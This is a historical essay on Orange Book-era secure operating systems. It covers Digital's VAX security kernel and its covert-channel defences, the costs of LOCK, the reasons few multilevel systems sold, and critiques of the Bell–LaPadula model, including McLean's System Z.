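The kernel controlled access to whole virtual machines and disks, and left control of individual files to VMS or ULTRIX. Every virtual machine and disk had a label with a Bell–LaPadula secrecy part and an integrity part, which recorded how trustworthy its contents were. The integrity rules came from Kenneth Biba's model, which reverses the secrecy rules to keep unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Label 1 dominated label 2 if its secrecy part dominated under the Bell–LaPadula test, i₁ ≤ i₂, and J₂ contained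 J₁, where i is the integrity level and J the set of integrity categories. A virtual machine could read a disk if its label dominated the disk's, but in general could write to it only if the labels were equal. A Secret virtual machine could therefore read an Unclassified disk of the same integrity, but could not alter it.

Someone who worked at several classifications could keep a session open in a virtual machine at each level and switch between them at one terminal by pressing the Break key, which connected the terminal directly to the kernel. No program in a virtual machine could intercept that key, so a Trojan horse could not imitate the kernel and steal a password. The kernel used the same key to confirm dangerous commands. If an administrator typed a command to delete a protected file, the kernel displayed what it was about to do and waited for a yes or no. The administrator could then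 see if a Trojan horse had substituted a different file name.

### Making the VAX imitate itself

The VAX was not designed for virtual machines. In 1974 the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what a processor needs to support them. They called an instruction "sensitive" if it reveals or changes the privileged state of the machine. When an unprivileged program executes a sensitive instruction, the instruction must trap, meaning the processor stops the program and hands control to the monitor. The monitor can then give the answer a separate computer would have given. Several VAX instructions broke this rule. One let any program find out, without a trap, which privilege mode it was running in, so an operating system in a virtual machine could have discovered that it was not in full control.

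The privilege modes caused a bigger problem. A VAX had four (kernel, executive, supervisor and user), and VMS used all of them. The security kernel needed the most privileged mode to itself, which left only three for VMS. Earlier virtual machine monitors had run only on processors with two modes, and Goldberg had not found a satisfactory way to handle more.

Digital solved this with ring compression, which Hall and Robinson (1991) explain in detail in *Virtualizing the VAX Architecture*. The monitor ran both the virtual kernel mode and the virtual executive mode in the real executive mode, and left supervisor and user modes as they were. A new register recorded which mode the virtual machine was supposed to be in. Whenever a program checked its mode, the processor returned the one in that register instead of the real one. The engineers did this by changing the microcode, the built-in program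 that controls how a processor carries out each instruction, without altering any circuits. On the VAX models they chose, they could load new microcode from outside.

The one gap compression left was that code in a virtual machine's executive mode could reach memory reserved for its kernel mode. Karger and his colleagues accepted this because VMS already let any program in executive mode switch to kernel mode at any time, and ULTRIX did not use executive mode. The gap did not weaken the barrier between virtual machines, since only the security kernel ran in the real kernel mode.

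The kernel also had to keep its own copy of every virtual machine's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. It filled in each copied entry when a program first needed it, and this took more of its time than any other single operation. The VAX hardware marked a page as changed without notifying any software, so the copies could stop matching the originals. The engineers therefore invented the "modify fault", a trap that occurs when a program first writes to an unchanged page, so that the kernel can update both tables.

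### Fourteen layers and 48,785 statements

The kernel had 14 layers, and code in each layer was allowed to call only the layers below it. Edsger Dijkstra had used this method in an operating system called THE, and Digital's design drew heavily on later plans for a Multics kernel. The bottom layer handled hardware interrupts, and the top layer handled user logins. Engineers could test a layer before the layers above it existed, and an examiner could understand it without reading them. All the layers ran in the same privileged mode, so the hardware could not enforce the rule. The team searched for forbidden upward calls with software tools and by eye, and found and removed several.

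The finished code had 48,785 executable statements, excluding comments and declarations. The table groups them by function, using the counts Karger and colleagues give for each layer.

| Function | Executable statements |
|---|---|
| Login, trusted commands and administration | 7,206 |
| Imitating the VAX processor and its device controllers | 8,237 |
| Virtual terminals and printers | 2,874 |
| Disk volumes and files | 5,515 |
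| Security audit | 543 |
| Scheduling and memory | 7,121 |
| Device drivers and interrupts | 8,107 |
| Start-up code and shared library routines | 9,182 |

The kernel was far larger than MITRE's demonstration, partly because Digital put all its trusted subjects inside it, where they got the same specification and review as the rest. The kernel itself managed the sharing of printers and printed a classification on every page. Examiners had all the trusted code in one place, but there was too much of it for one person to check instruction by instruction.

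The team left whatever it could out of the kernel. The kernel gave each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory and left paging, the movement of data between memory and disk, to VMS and ULTRIX. The memory of all active virtual machines therefore had to fit in the computer's memory at once, which limited how many could run. The kernel's own files could not grow after they were created.

The engineers began writing the kernel in PL/I, which Karger and others on the team knew from earlier operating systems, because the Pascal compiler available then was not good enough. Halfway through, they switched to Pascal, whose strict type checking catches more errors. They also rewrote the slowest routines in assembly language. Some bugs came from engineers who misunderstood how to pass data between PL/I and Pascal, and the team advised future kernel builders to use only one language.

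For the A1 design proof, the team wrote a formal specification in a language called Ina Jo and used a program that helped construct the proofs. The specification was about 12,400 lines long and not quite complete when the team published its figures. The team said that a successful proof could not rule out errors in the code, but writing the specification had exposed several bugs. The team thought it useful to have one person write the code and another specify it, even if nobody proved anything. Boyer and Moore had distrusted this arrangement, but Digital's team found that checking the code against the specification was a thorough way to review it.

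### Covert channels and fuzzy time

A kernel that isolates virtual machines perfectly on paper may still leak information through the hardware they share. The larger VAX 8800 models had multiple processors that shared one bus to main memory. A Trojan horse in a Top Secret virtual machine could send a 1 by flooding the bus with requests and a 0 by making none. A program in an Unclassified virtual machine on another processor could read the message by timing its own memory accesses.

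Digital could not give each virtual machine its own bus, so Wei-Ming Hu, one of its engineers, made every clock that a virtual machine could see inaccurate. The receiver needs an accurate clock to tell a slow access from a fast one. The kernel added random variation to the regular timer interrupts and to the times when it announced that a disk or terminal operation had finished, because a program could use those announcements as a clock too. Hu called the technique fuzzy time. A receiver could still average out the noise by repeating each measurement many times, but this slowed the leak, which was as much as the KVM/370 team had thought possible. Administrators with the right privilege could switch the kernel's covert channel defences on or off.

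Fuzzy time did not help with leaks that needed no clock. Karger and his colleague John Wray found one in disks that save time by serving requests in the order the moving arm reaches them. If virtual machines at different security levels share a disk, one can leave the arm near the inner or the outer edge. The other then asks for data from both sides and learns where the arm was from which request finishes first.

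The team dealt with other channels through the kernel's design. Operating systems often keep a common pool of memory for temporary use, and a program can signal by emptying the pool so that another program's request fails. Digital's kernel had no such pools. It set each table's maximum size and reserved the memory when the computer started.

### The locked laboratory

Karger's Multics trap door had shown how much harm an intruder could do from a supplier's development machine. At Digital, his team kept its development computer off the company's internal network, in a laboratory that only team members could enter. The laboratory contained a second locked room, and key cards controlled both doors. To protect deliveries, Digital had developed tamper-evident seals for the hardware and planned to ship the software separately from the program customers would use to check it, so that an attacker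 who intercepted one shipment could not alter both.

Every change to the code, however small, went through a design review and a code review. Engineers added their work to the running system at least once a week and sometimes twice a day, each time after a standard set of tests. Every two weeks the team also ran a 30-hour set of tests on the user commands.

From the late 1980s the team used the kernel for its own development work. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers logged in to virtual machines on a VAX 8800 to edit, compile and write documents. As far as they knew, no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team. Using the kernel every day gave them a reason to fix its slow or awkward parts.

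### Half the speed of an ordinary VAX

Speed had been a problem from the start. VMS first ran in a virtual machine on 19 July 1984, on a small VAX-11/730 that the team had chosen because its microcode was easy to change. That prototype was extremely slow, but tuning made it at least ten times faster before the team moved to the larger VAX 8800, where it had to redo the microcode changes.

The goal was for software in a virtual machine to run at least half as fast as normal. Hall and Robinson report that, in benchmarks, a mixture of editing and transaction processing under VMS ran at 47 to 48 per cent of its speed on an unmodified VAX 8800. That result depended on an experimental improvement that kept page tables for several programs at once. The improvement had cut the number of interruptions by about 80 per cent when memory was sufficient, but the team had no time to make it fully reliable.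 Karger and his colleagues give a wider range of 30 to 90 per cent, depending on the work. Both figures are consistent with a typical customer losing about half of the machine's speed.

The engineers had not expected the 50 per cent goal to be hard to reach when they set it. One difficulty was that VMS very often changes its interrupt priority, which determines which hardware events may interrupt it. The VAX 8800 did this extremely quickly, but the kernel had to trap and emulate the operation, which took ten to twelve times as long. The prototype had handled it in microcode, but the 8800 had no room left for that. IBM had improved its own virtual machines by adapting its operating systems to run on them. Digital could do little of this because it wanted to keep VMS and ULTRIX almost unchanged, and because the kernel could not rely on information from an untrusted operating system.

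### The cancellation

By late 1989 Digital's kernel ran the company's two operating systems and their applications, and its own developers used it every day. The team had written nine manuals to the same standard as the VMS manuals. That September, Digital's *Engineering Yellow Book* (1989), an internal reference that included a calendar of planned product announcements, still had a separate section for Secure Systems. Digital cancelled the kernel about six months later.

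The evaluation lagged behind the code. In the spring of 1990, Karger and colleagues wrote that the project was still in the NCSC's design analysis phase, when evaluators studied a system's design before formally evaluating the product. The specification was unfinished, and the team was still planning its tests of whether outsiders could break in. In a retrospective the following year, the team wrote that the kernel was about to enter formal evaluation. By either account the kernel had no rating and would not have had one soon, since BLACKER's evaluation took five years.

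Participants also disagree about what Digital cancelled. The papers of 1990 and 1991 both call the kernel a "research effort" and state that Digital had made no commitment to sell it. Lipner, writing long afterwards, treats it as a commercial product. His description fits the evidence better. The team's five stated goals included meeting the requirements of a commercial software product, and the project included nine manuals and tamper-evident shipping seals, which a research project does not need. The disclaimers were probably meant to keep customers from reading the papers as a promise to sell it.

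Hall and Robinson, writing after the cancellation, gave no reason for it and mentioned only what the team would have done "if the project had continued". More than 20 years later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) included the cancellation among the project's lessons in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*. Participants have cited low sales forecasts, missing features, export rules and ageing hardware. The papers written at the time help in judging how well the evidence supports each explanation.

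The low sales forecast is believable. In *Secure system development in industry*, two of Digital's own security specialists, Gasser and Lipner (1988), had compared the threats customers faced with the Orange Book classes and found that customers throughout a large manufacturer's market needed C2, four classes below A1. The kernel's designers acknowledged that customers who did need to separate classifications could instead buy a separate computer for each level or use one computer for each level in turn. A kernel that took half the machine's capacity compared badly with a second VAX, which needed no new software and no A1 certificate. The kernel was better only for people who needed to read less secret data from a more secret session, or who worked at so many levels that separate machines became impractical.

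The missing features made that comparison worse. The kernel supported terminals and disks attached directly to the computer, but it could connect virtual machines to a network only through slow terminal lines. Digital was by then a leading supplier of Ethernet equipment, and the announcement calendar in the *Engineering Yellow Book* included a new Ethernet bridge. Digital had put all the device drivers inside the kernel, so to add fast networking, the team would have had to specify and review the network code and examine it for covert channels.

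The hardware problem came from the decision to change the microcode. The kernel ran on five VAX models, the 8530, 8550, 8700, 8800 and 8810, but not on the 8820, 8830 or 8840, which had different microcode and consoles. Each new type of processor needed its own version of the microcode changes. Digital projected that it would ship its new VAX 9000 mainframe, code-named Aquarius, in December 1989. A customer who bought the kernel in 1990 would have had to run it on a computer that Digital was already replacing.

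Export rules would have reduced sales abroad, but they cannot have been a surprise, because Karger's team had expected such controls, and a small market, when it chose between the emulator and the virtual machine monitor in the early 1980s. Digital started the project despite both. Its forecast may have fallen during the decade, but the features and the hardware had certainly fallen further behind, and both problems grew each year that the kernel remained unfinished. A sudden loss of the market therefore does not explain the cancellation. Digital had built a product for a few customers, and by the time it was nearly ready, they would have had to accept half the speed, an old model of computer and almost no networking.

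### What was lost and what others reused

Lipner reports that the kernel's source code and detailed design documents seem to be gone. The published papers and a patent on the virtual machine design, which Karger and two colleagues obtained in 1988, still explain the principles well, but nobody could rebuild the system from them. Schell could try to sell GEMSOS again years later because its code had survived. Digital's kernel had taken about nine years, and its specification, test programs and reviewed code were the most expensive parts to produce.

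Digital kept only one piece of the design, the modify fault, which it added to the standard VAX architecture as an option for any operating system. Engineers later used ring compression, or something very close to it, in virtual machine monitors for Intel's personal computer processors, which also had more than two privilege levels and instructions that broke Popek and Goldberg's rule. They moved the guest operating system out of the most privileged level, as Digital had done, until Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines in the mid-2000s.

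In 2016 David Kohlbrenner and Hovav Shacham adapted Digital's fuzzy time for the Firefox web browser, where a script on one page could use an accurate clock to learn about a user's activity on other pages.

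## The first explanation: too few customers

Lipner, the manager responsible for the VAX kernel, cancelled it because he did not think Digital could sell enough copies. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. In his history of the Orange Book, Lipner gives a similar explanation for the whole programme. He concludes that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products, and that customers did not value the changes the Orange Book required. He knew one manufacturer's forecasts at first hand, but he was also explaining his own decision.

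Government requirements were only one influence on what a company like IBM or Digital built next. If most customers would pay for a feature, or at least put up with it, the company could include it in the standard product. Most large manufacturers did this with the C2 features. If only the armed forces wanted a feature, it usually went into a separate product, and that product's few buyers had to cover its whole cost.

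### Fixed costs and the number of sales

Designing, writing, proving and testing an operating system costs as much for ten customers as for ten thousand, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. If this fixed cost is F, and the margin on each system (its price less the cost of building, delivering and supporting it) is m, the manufacturer breaks even after selling F/m systems. A manufacturer that expects to sell only N systems therefore needs a margin of F/N on each to break even.

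The most detailed public cost records for a high-assurance system come from LOCK. Its contract with the NSA required the developers to log their hours against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors checked the logs. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, sorted these records to identify the work that high assurance added. He puts the project's cost from 1987 to 1992 at about $23 million. The table gives the hours spent on software.

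| Activity | Ordinary development hours | Added assurance hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption unit | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Lockix, the imitation of Unix | 18,250 | None | None |
| System engineering | 28,848 | None counted separately | None |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | None counted separately | None |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

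In his 2013 talk, Smith said the trusted computing base took 211,000 hours, but in this breakdown that total covers all the software. The trusted computing base took 102,029 hours, including its formal specifications and proofs. Smith thinks the 58 per cent may be somewhat too high, because he could not work out how much of the system engineering and testing belonged to the trusted computing base. But it also leaves out the A1 evaluation, which LOCK never completed.

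The developers spent about $9 million more over the next two years to turn LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, bringing the total cost of a usable product to about $32 million. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, and half of the guard's development effort went into making it faster and more dependable.

Smith gives no selling price, so the margin of $50,000 per system used here is an assumption. At that margin, a private company that had paid the whole $32 million itself would have broken even after selling 640 systems. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs.

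The next table instead starts from an assumed number of sales and gives the margin each sale would need. Its last column estimates how much of that margin would pay for the added assurance work of 1987 to 1992. The estimate assumes that every hour worked on LOCK, including hours spent on management and hardware, cost the same, which puts the added assurance work at about $4.1 million of the $23 million.

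| Systems sold (assumed) | Margin needed on each | Part that pays for assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,070,000 | $138,000 |
| 300 | $107,000 | $13,800 |
| 3,000 | $10,700 | $1,380 |
| 30,000 | $1,070 | $138 |

These figures leave out interest, evaluation and the cost of later versions, so the company would have needed higher margins than they show. At 30 sales it would need more than $900,000 a system even if it did no assurance work. Assurance was a fairly small part of the cost, and most of the money went on building another operating system for very few customers, who could already buy one whose costs were shared by thousands of others. At 30,000 sales, assurance would have cost about as much per copy as a minor accessory. But a manufacturer could only reach that volume by selling to businesses, and it would have had to restructure its standard product to meet B2 or above.

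The hours spent on LOCK also help to explain why Honeywell aimed for B3 when it moved SCOMP to newer hardware. Formal work on LOCK's trusted computing base added about 22 per cent to the rest of the software effort. Honeywell's marketing staff thought an A1 rating would attract at most 5 per cent more customers than B3. With costs like LOCK's, the extra SCOMP sales would have paid for the proofs only if the B3 version already earned more than four times its development cost, and the original SCOMP had never broken even. This calculation slightly overstates the saving from choosing B3, which also required some formal work.

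The risk of evaluation discouraged companies even when someone else had paid for development. The government had covered LOCK's $23 million cost, so Secure Computing did not have to recover that money from its customers, and government consultants had already reviewed the specifications and proofs. But an evaluation team might still have demanded expensive changes to the documents or objected to the design. Smith writes that the company, new and struggling, could not take that risk. It gave its evidence directly to its military customers, who used it in place of a rating.

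Large manufacturers also had reason to hesitate. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies study, describes secure systems as a risky investment because they were expensive to develop and the market looked small. The first company to offer one might be able to charge extra for a year or two. Rivals would have needed years to match an A1 system, so that advantage could have lasted longer, but only if customers cared about the rating.

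### What business customers wanted

The government had hoped that businesses would supply the missing volume. *Trusted Computer Systems* (Turn 1981), a RAND study for the Pentagon's Computer Security Initiative, examined the need for such systems in civilian agencies, state and local governments and private companies. According to Lipner, the Orange Book also assumed that commercial customers in general would require and value mandatory controls.

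Lipner had tried to find a business use for mandatory controls. In 1982, while at Digital, he published a conference paper called "Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications" ("non-discretionary" meant mandatory). Few companies have Top Secret files, but many want to stop their programmers from tampering with live accounts. The Bell–LaPadula rules can do this if categories stand for kinds of work.

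Suppose a company gives its live payroll program the category P, its payroll data the categories P and D, and its programmers' test files the category T, all at the same level. A clerk whose label is {P, D} can run the program, because {P, D} contains P, and can update the data, because the labels are equal. The clerk cannot alter the program, because that would be writing down. A programmer whose label is {T} can neither read the payroll data nor change the live program, because {T} shares no category with their labels. Each time the programmer finishes a new version, somebody with special authority has to make an exception to the rules and relabel it before the clerk can run it.

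A company could get much of the protection of mandatory controls from ordinary file permissions and a rule about who installs software. Lipner reports that, despite briefings and a few papers on commercial uses, it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers did not require these controls and would not use them.

Four years earlier, Chalmers (1986), a security specialist at the Bank of California, had described the same indifference in *An Analysis Of The Differences Between The Computer Security Practices*. She wrote that security experts were often puzzled when private companies showed so little interest in their products. Over the previous decade, several products had found no substantial market despite elegant designs, careful construction and independent certification. Most had originated in requests from the Department of Defense. Her account is useful because banks, which had money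 to protect and regularly paid for security, were among the most likely private buyers.

The results of LOCK's assurance work also suggest why a bank would not pay for it. Formal methods were effective at finding flaws in LOCK's multilevel security. They found 68 per cent of those the team detected, and took 47 per cent of the hours that Smith counts as assurance. But in the team's 90-day study of the mail guard, only about 12 per cent of the recorded flaws involved multilevel security. A company with no classified files would have paid to remove that 12 per cent and still had to test for the rest.

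Business customers did not object to every mandatory control, though. LOCK also had a mechanism called type enforcement, which assigns each running program to a domain and each piece of data to a type. A table lists what each domain may do with each type, and even a privileged user cannot override it. In 1994 Secure Computing used this mechanism in Sidewinder, a commercial firewall that controlled traffic between a company's network and the Internet. A firewall's manufacturer can fill in the table before delivery, so the customer's employees do not need clearances or labels. Sidewinder shows that the company thought businesses would accept mandatory control when they did not have to administer it, but Smith gives no sales figures that would show whether the market was large.

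Commercial buyers also had little interest in independent evaluation. In his 2013 talk, Smith estimated from magazine reviews published in 2003 and 2004 that only 3 to 6 per cent of the security products reviewed had passed any government evaluation, though the share was nearer 20 per cent for firewalls. These estimates date from after the Orange Book period. They also include products evaluated at low grades of assurance, so demand for high assurance was presumably smaller still.

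### Secure Xenix and the climb that did not happen

IBM's decision to give away Secure Xenix is stronger evidence of weak demand than a company's refusal to start a project. IBM had already paid for the development, so it had reason to keep selling the system as long as sales covered the continuing costs of marketing, support, updates and evaluation. Giving it to Trusted Information Systems suggests that IBM did not expect sales to cover those costs. IBM may also have had other plans for the personal computer, and the published accounts do not include its forecasts.

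Secure Xenix also lacked several handicaps of other high-assurance systems. It was based on Unix, which many programmers knew, and it needed no special machine. Trusted Information Systems thought the product worth evaluating twice. The market was too small for a manufacturer of standard operating systems like IBM, but it could support a security consultancy with government clients. SCOMP's successors likewise lasted for decades under specialist owners.

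Manufacturers did not move up from C2 to A1 as the NCSC had expected. Lipner counts 12 evaluations completed at C2 by 1990, three at B1 and only three at B2 or above. B1 later became more popular, but it was about as far as manufacturers could go by adding functions to products they already sold. Reaching B2 meant restructuring the system, which was a new fixed cost. Weak demand could explain why manufacturers stopped at B1, but so could the size of the step to B2, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

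Evaluation had a fixed cost, even at modest grades. According to a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, a medium-assurance evaluation under the scheme that replaced the Orange Book cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took nine to 25 months. Smith observed that some companies set up a permanent staff for this work, trained their salespeople to promote the result and kept having products evaluated. Others tried once and decided that the benefit was too small.

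### The need that did not become sales

Bell and Schell, whose work shaped the Orange Book, reject the conclusion that nobody needed these systems. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), Bell argued that the model and the related engineering had identified security principles that still held, and he reconsidered them for the computers and networks of the time. Schell acted on the same belief by leading high-assurance companies after he left the Air Force, as the Charles Babbage Institute's *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012) describes. Those companies also gave him a commercial interest in this view.

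Their reply, which others who worked on these systems share, is that low sales do not prove a low need. Suppose two manufacturers compete for a contract that asks for B2, and one spends an extra $4 million on assurance to meet the requirement. If the buyer then accepts the other's cheaper C2 system, the first manufacturer has lost that $4 million, and neither company will spend it next time. The buyer may need B2 as much as before, but nobody will offer it. On this account, the sales figures reflect what purchasers would settle for, and officials did often waive strong security requirements before they signed a contract.

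This reply is convincing for the armed forces, whose need for multilevel systems is well documented. The Military Airlift Command and the Pentagon data centre had asked for them by the early 1970s. When personal computers and local networks replaced shared machines, military organisations mostly built a separate network for each classification. According to Smith, staff then carried disks and tapes by hand between networks, a slow and risky practice known as "sneakernet". The mail guard existed because people on Secret networks still had to exchange messages with people outside them.

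The reply is much weaker for businesses. A bank that had never classified its files would have gained little from a multilevel system, however firmly it insisted on quality. Defence buyers who demanded high assurance could perhaps have created a few hundred sales, but not the tens of thousands needed to make it cheap, so they would have had to pay the higher price.

Lipner's argument does not settle whether the government could have afforded secure systems of its own. The Anderson panel thought the Air Force was losing $100 million a year. If a system like LOCK had recovered only a tenth of that, the savings would have matched its $32 million development cost in a little over three years, not counting the cost of the machines and of converting to them. The panel's figure may have been far too high. But the government did pay for LOCK, BLACKER and the labels in Multics, so it was not obviously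 too small a customer to fund such systems, though it was too small to make IBM or Digital rebuild their main products.

Personal risk also kept some officials from buying what their organisations needed. Smith heard defence officials call multilevel computers "felony boxes", because anyone who set up a system that leaked classified data could face serious legal penalties. Separate networks cost the organisation more and made work harder, but they were safer for the official who approved them.

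The military did buy a multilevel product when it performed one urgent job. The mail guard was first installed in 1994 and went into service at military sites around the world. Users on the Secret network had to check by hand that each outgoing message contained nothing classified before the guard would pass it on. To deliver the message, the guard's software had to bypass LOCK's rule against writing data to a lower classification level.

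## The second explanation: the military security model did not fit the work

The mail guard had to bypass the rule against writing down, and some of the people who built high-assurance systems think this points to the main reason so few sold. Office work, even in military offices, constantly requires people to pass information to a lower security level, which the systems were built to prevent. On this view, customers stayed away because the systems got in the way of their work, and a lower price would not have changed that.

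Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who once tried to build a multilevel system at AT&T, calls multilevel security "a security dead end" in a statement printed in Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024), a report for SRI. He thinks it is too inflexible outside the Defense Department and probably inside it. He argues that nobody can use such a system without trusted guards to pass information between levels, and that the hard part of a guard's job is judging what the information means. Lipner largely agrees, writing in the same report that problems of usability and complexity were probably a major reason too few customers wanted to buy.

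### The Military Message Experiment

The best evidence about users comes from a trial in a working headquarters. In the late 1960s, slow delivery of critical messages had worsened two crises involving American ships, the USS *Liberty* and the USS *Pueblo*. In June 1975, after Congress investigated, the Pentagon ordered work on secure interactive message systems. ARPA, the Navy and Pacific Command headquarters agreed to try one. From May 1977 to September 1979, operations staff at the headquarters in Hawaii used a program called SIGMA, on 25 terminals, to read, file, draft, review and release military messages. Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff reported the results for the Naval Research Laboratory in *Military Message Experiment* (1982).

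SIGMA had no security kernel and ran on an ordinary, insecure operating system. Its developers at the University of Southern California made it behave to its users as if a kernel were enforcing the rules. This let the experimenters find out whether people could work under the rules before anyone paid for a kernel. The terminal screen had several windows, which could show material at different classifications. One set of lights showed the level of the window in use, and another showed the highest level on the screen.

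A preliminary design applied the rule against writing down strictly, with no trusted programs, and it failed on replies. When an officer answered a message, SIGMA could fill in the addressees, urgency, subject and references from the original. If the original was Secret and the answer Unclassified, the program had to read a Secret file and write parts of it into an Unclassified one. A Trojan horse would do the same, and a kernel cannot distinguish the two, so it must block both. Officers therefore could not use the automatic reply when their answer was classified lower than the original, and in early discussions they made clear that this was unacceptable. The designers then added a trusted process that could move information to a lower classification under controlled conditions.

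Users also had to choose a classification before they began to write, and if they guessed too high, they had to go through a slow review to lower it. The military network labelled whole messages, so SIGMA protected every part of a Secret message as Secret. An officer who copied an unclassified paragraph from a Secret message had to check the text and formally downgrade it. Labelling each paragraph would have avoided this, but the system would have had far more labels to check.

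SIGMA also made users press a key to confirm each transfer to a lower level. Programs of its kind contained about half a million instructions, far too many to verify, so the designers wanted to be sure that none of them could downgrade anything without the user's knowledge. Interviews at the end of the trial showed that most users found the confirmations a nuisance and few understood the security model or the purpose of the key, which made the confirmations a weak defence against a Trojan horse. Wilson and colleagues offered three reasons for these responses: the staff with the fullest training had moved to other posts, everyone worked in a Top Secret area where security was rarely on their minds, and they trusted computers completely.

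This experiment went fairly well, although Lipner cites it for its usability problems. Most users did not find the controls too restrictive, and the headquarters tried to keep SIGMA when the experiment ended. Wilson and colleagues concluded that an acceptable interface for a kernel-based message system was "difficult" to design but "not impossible". The experiment therefore shows that users rejected the strict rule but could accept a relaxed one. It is weaker evidence about a real product, because the trusted process that made SIGMA tolerable never had to pass a security examination.

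### What each exception costs

Bell and LaPadula applied their rule against writing down only to a set of programs they called S′. Programs outside S′ are the trusted subjects, and a proof that the system keeps secrets from flowing downward does not cover them. Each time designers take a program out of S′ to make the system easier to use, the proof covers less of the system, and an examiner has to find some other reason to trust that program.

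A program that downgrades information is harder to verify than a kernel. An examiner can check a kernel against a precise requirement, that it never permits a forbidden access. A downgrading program has to release the right paragraph and hold back the wrong one, and whether a paragraph gives away a secret depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows. A formal model of labels can't determine that. The amount of trusted code outside the kernel could also be substantial, and in SCOMP it was half of the trusted software.

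Lipner recalls that staff using the Pentagon's Multics wanted its electronic mail program to let them write down, so the system included an extension for this. The extension's makers claimed it had little effect on the trusted computing base, but Lipner remembers doubting them. It was acceptable only because B2, the class Multics was aiming at, did not require a minimal trusted computing base. At B3 or A1 it would have been much harder to justify. Lipner adds that the Military Airlift Command, whose needs had helped to start the programme, would have faced the same problem. For instance, when a classified mission took an aircraft, uncleared schedulers would have had to learn that it was unavailable.

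Even the NSA ended up changing the rules on its own Multics, called Dockmaster, according to Tom Van Vleck, who helped to implement the Multics labels. He told Neumann that these local changes were "probably 'illegal'". He also admits that he never used a Multics with the labels switched on.

Researchers knew by the early 1980s that this was a general problem. *Implementing message systems in multilevel secure environments* (1982) surveyed 16 approaches and treated planned departures from the Bell–LaPadula model for users' convenience as one of the two main influences on a design. Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory went further with a model, published in 1984, that defined security for the application instead of the operating system. In a retrospective, they list the message experiment among the experiences that led them to this approach. Their model described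 what should happen to messages and gave users roles, with rules that users could read and understand more easily than the *-property. But the laboratory never built a trustworthy version of the system, so nobody knows whether it would have worked better in an office.

### A shop on the web

Bellovin argues that the rules fit the Internet even worse than they fit a headquarters. His example is an online shop that keeps its customers' card numbers and purchases in a database. Anyone can connect, so the customer's end of the connection is Unclassified. The shop's end must then be Unclassified too, because the two computers must send data in both directions. Karger (2005) explains in *Multi-Level Security Requirements for Hypervisors* that a computer receiving data normally sends back an acknowledgement, and an acknowledgement from a higher level to a lower one is a write-down. One-way connections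 exist, but they need a trusted intermediary that stores everything the receiver has not yet accepted, and common file-transfer protocols cannot run over them.

If the whole shop is Unclassified, the rules do not protect customers from one another. The shop could give each customer a separate category, labelling the first customer's data {C₁}, the second's {C₂}, and so on. Bellovin asks whether everyone on the planet would need a category, and who would check that each visitor was entitled to theirs. At least part of the web server would have to be a trusted program, because it must identify each visitor and start a process with the right label.

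He also asks what label the billing system should have. A billing program that handles orders from n customers must read data labelled {C₁} to {Cₙ}, so under the Bell–LaPadula rules its own label must contain all n categories. To send the first customer a receipt, it must write to something labelled {C₁}, which the kernel blocks because {C₁} does not contain the other categories. Every customer should also see how many copies of a book remain, so the stock count cannot carry any customer's category, and a customer's purchase therefore cannot reduce it without writing down. Both tasks need a trusted subject, as do most of a shop's operations.

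Hospital records are harder still. A specialist at Columbia's medical centre told Bellovin that its system had about 160 different permissions, and twice that many once it allowed for patients whose records needed extra care. Around the end of the 1990s, Bellovin himself tried to control access to very sensitive company data at AT&T. He gave up because the system needed guards everywhere to move information between levels, and so many people would have had to write them that he did not believe they would all be correct.

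These arguments explain why nobody revived multilevel systems for the web, but not why SCOMP or Digital's kernel failed, because online shops came later. They also do not prove that business had no use for labels. Karger, by then at IBM, thought multilevel security could be extremely useful in commerce, and cited a design for a frequent-flyer smart card and an IBM model that covered many organisations at once. Both were research proposals, and he gave no evidence of sales.

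The military rule alone may not explain why these systems sold poorly, because models made for business also seem to have been little used. Lipner says he believes his 1982 paper on commercial uses of mandatory controls is still required reading for a professional security examination, but he does not think anyone has ever done anything with it. He says much the same of the Clark–Wilson model, which was designed in 1987 around the way companies protect their accounts. If companies ignored even a formal model that suited them, a better model might not have sold many more systems.

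### System Z

McLean, a researcher at the Naval Research Laboratory, attacked the foundations of the Bell–LaPadula model in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). Under the model's Basic Security Theorem, a system that starts secure stays secure if every change obeys the rules. McLean pointed out that the theorem defines a safe change as one that leads to a secure state, so it holds for any definition of "secure state". It would still hold if a secure state were defined as one in which every user reads files above their clearance.

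He made the point with an imaginary computer, System Z, which starts in a secure state and can do only one thing. Whenever any program asks for any kind of access to any file, System Z takes three steps:

- It lowers every user, program and file to the lowest classification.
- It enters the requested permission in the table of discretionary permissions.
- It grants the access.

An uncleared user who asks for a Top Secret war plan therefore gets it. Every state of System Z is still secure by the model's definition. Neither rule is broken, because all the labels are now equal and each dominates the others, and the table contains the necessary permission. The Orange Book had stated that the *-property was sufficient to stop Trojan horses from compromising information. McLean said System Z showed this to be false.

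Some colleagues replied that the model relied on an unstated principle called "tranquility", which holds that labels do not change while a system runs. McLean answered that the 1976 statement of the model did not include this principle, and that one of the rules Bell and LaPadula had written for Multics violated it. He thought a model with fixed labels would be too restrictive for practical use. He proposed putting conditions on changes of state as well as on states, but he had no independent definition of security to test this against and did not claim to have found the right one. He suggested that there were several concepts of security, and that people should work out which one suited each application.

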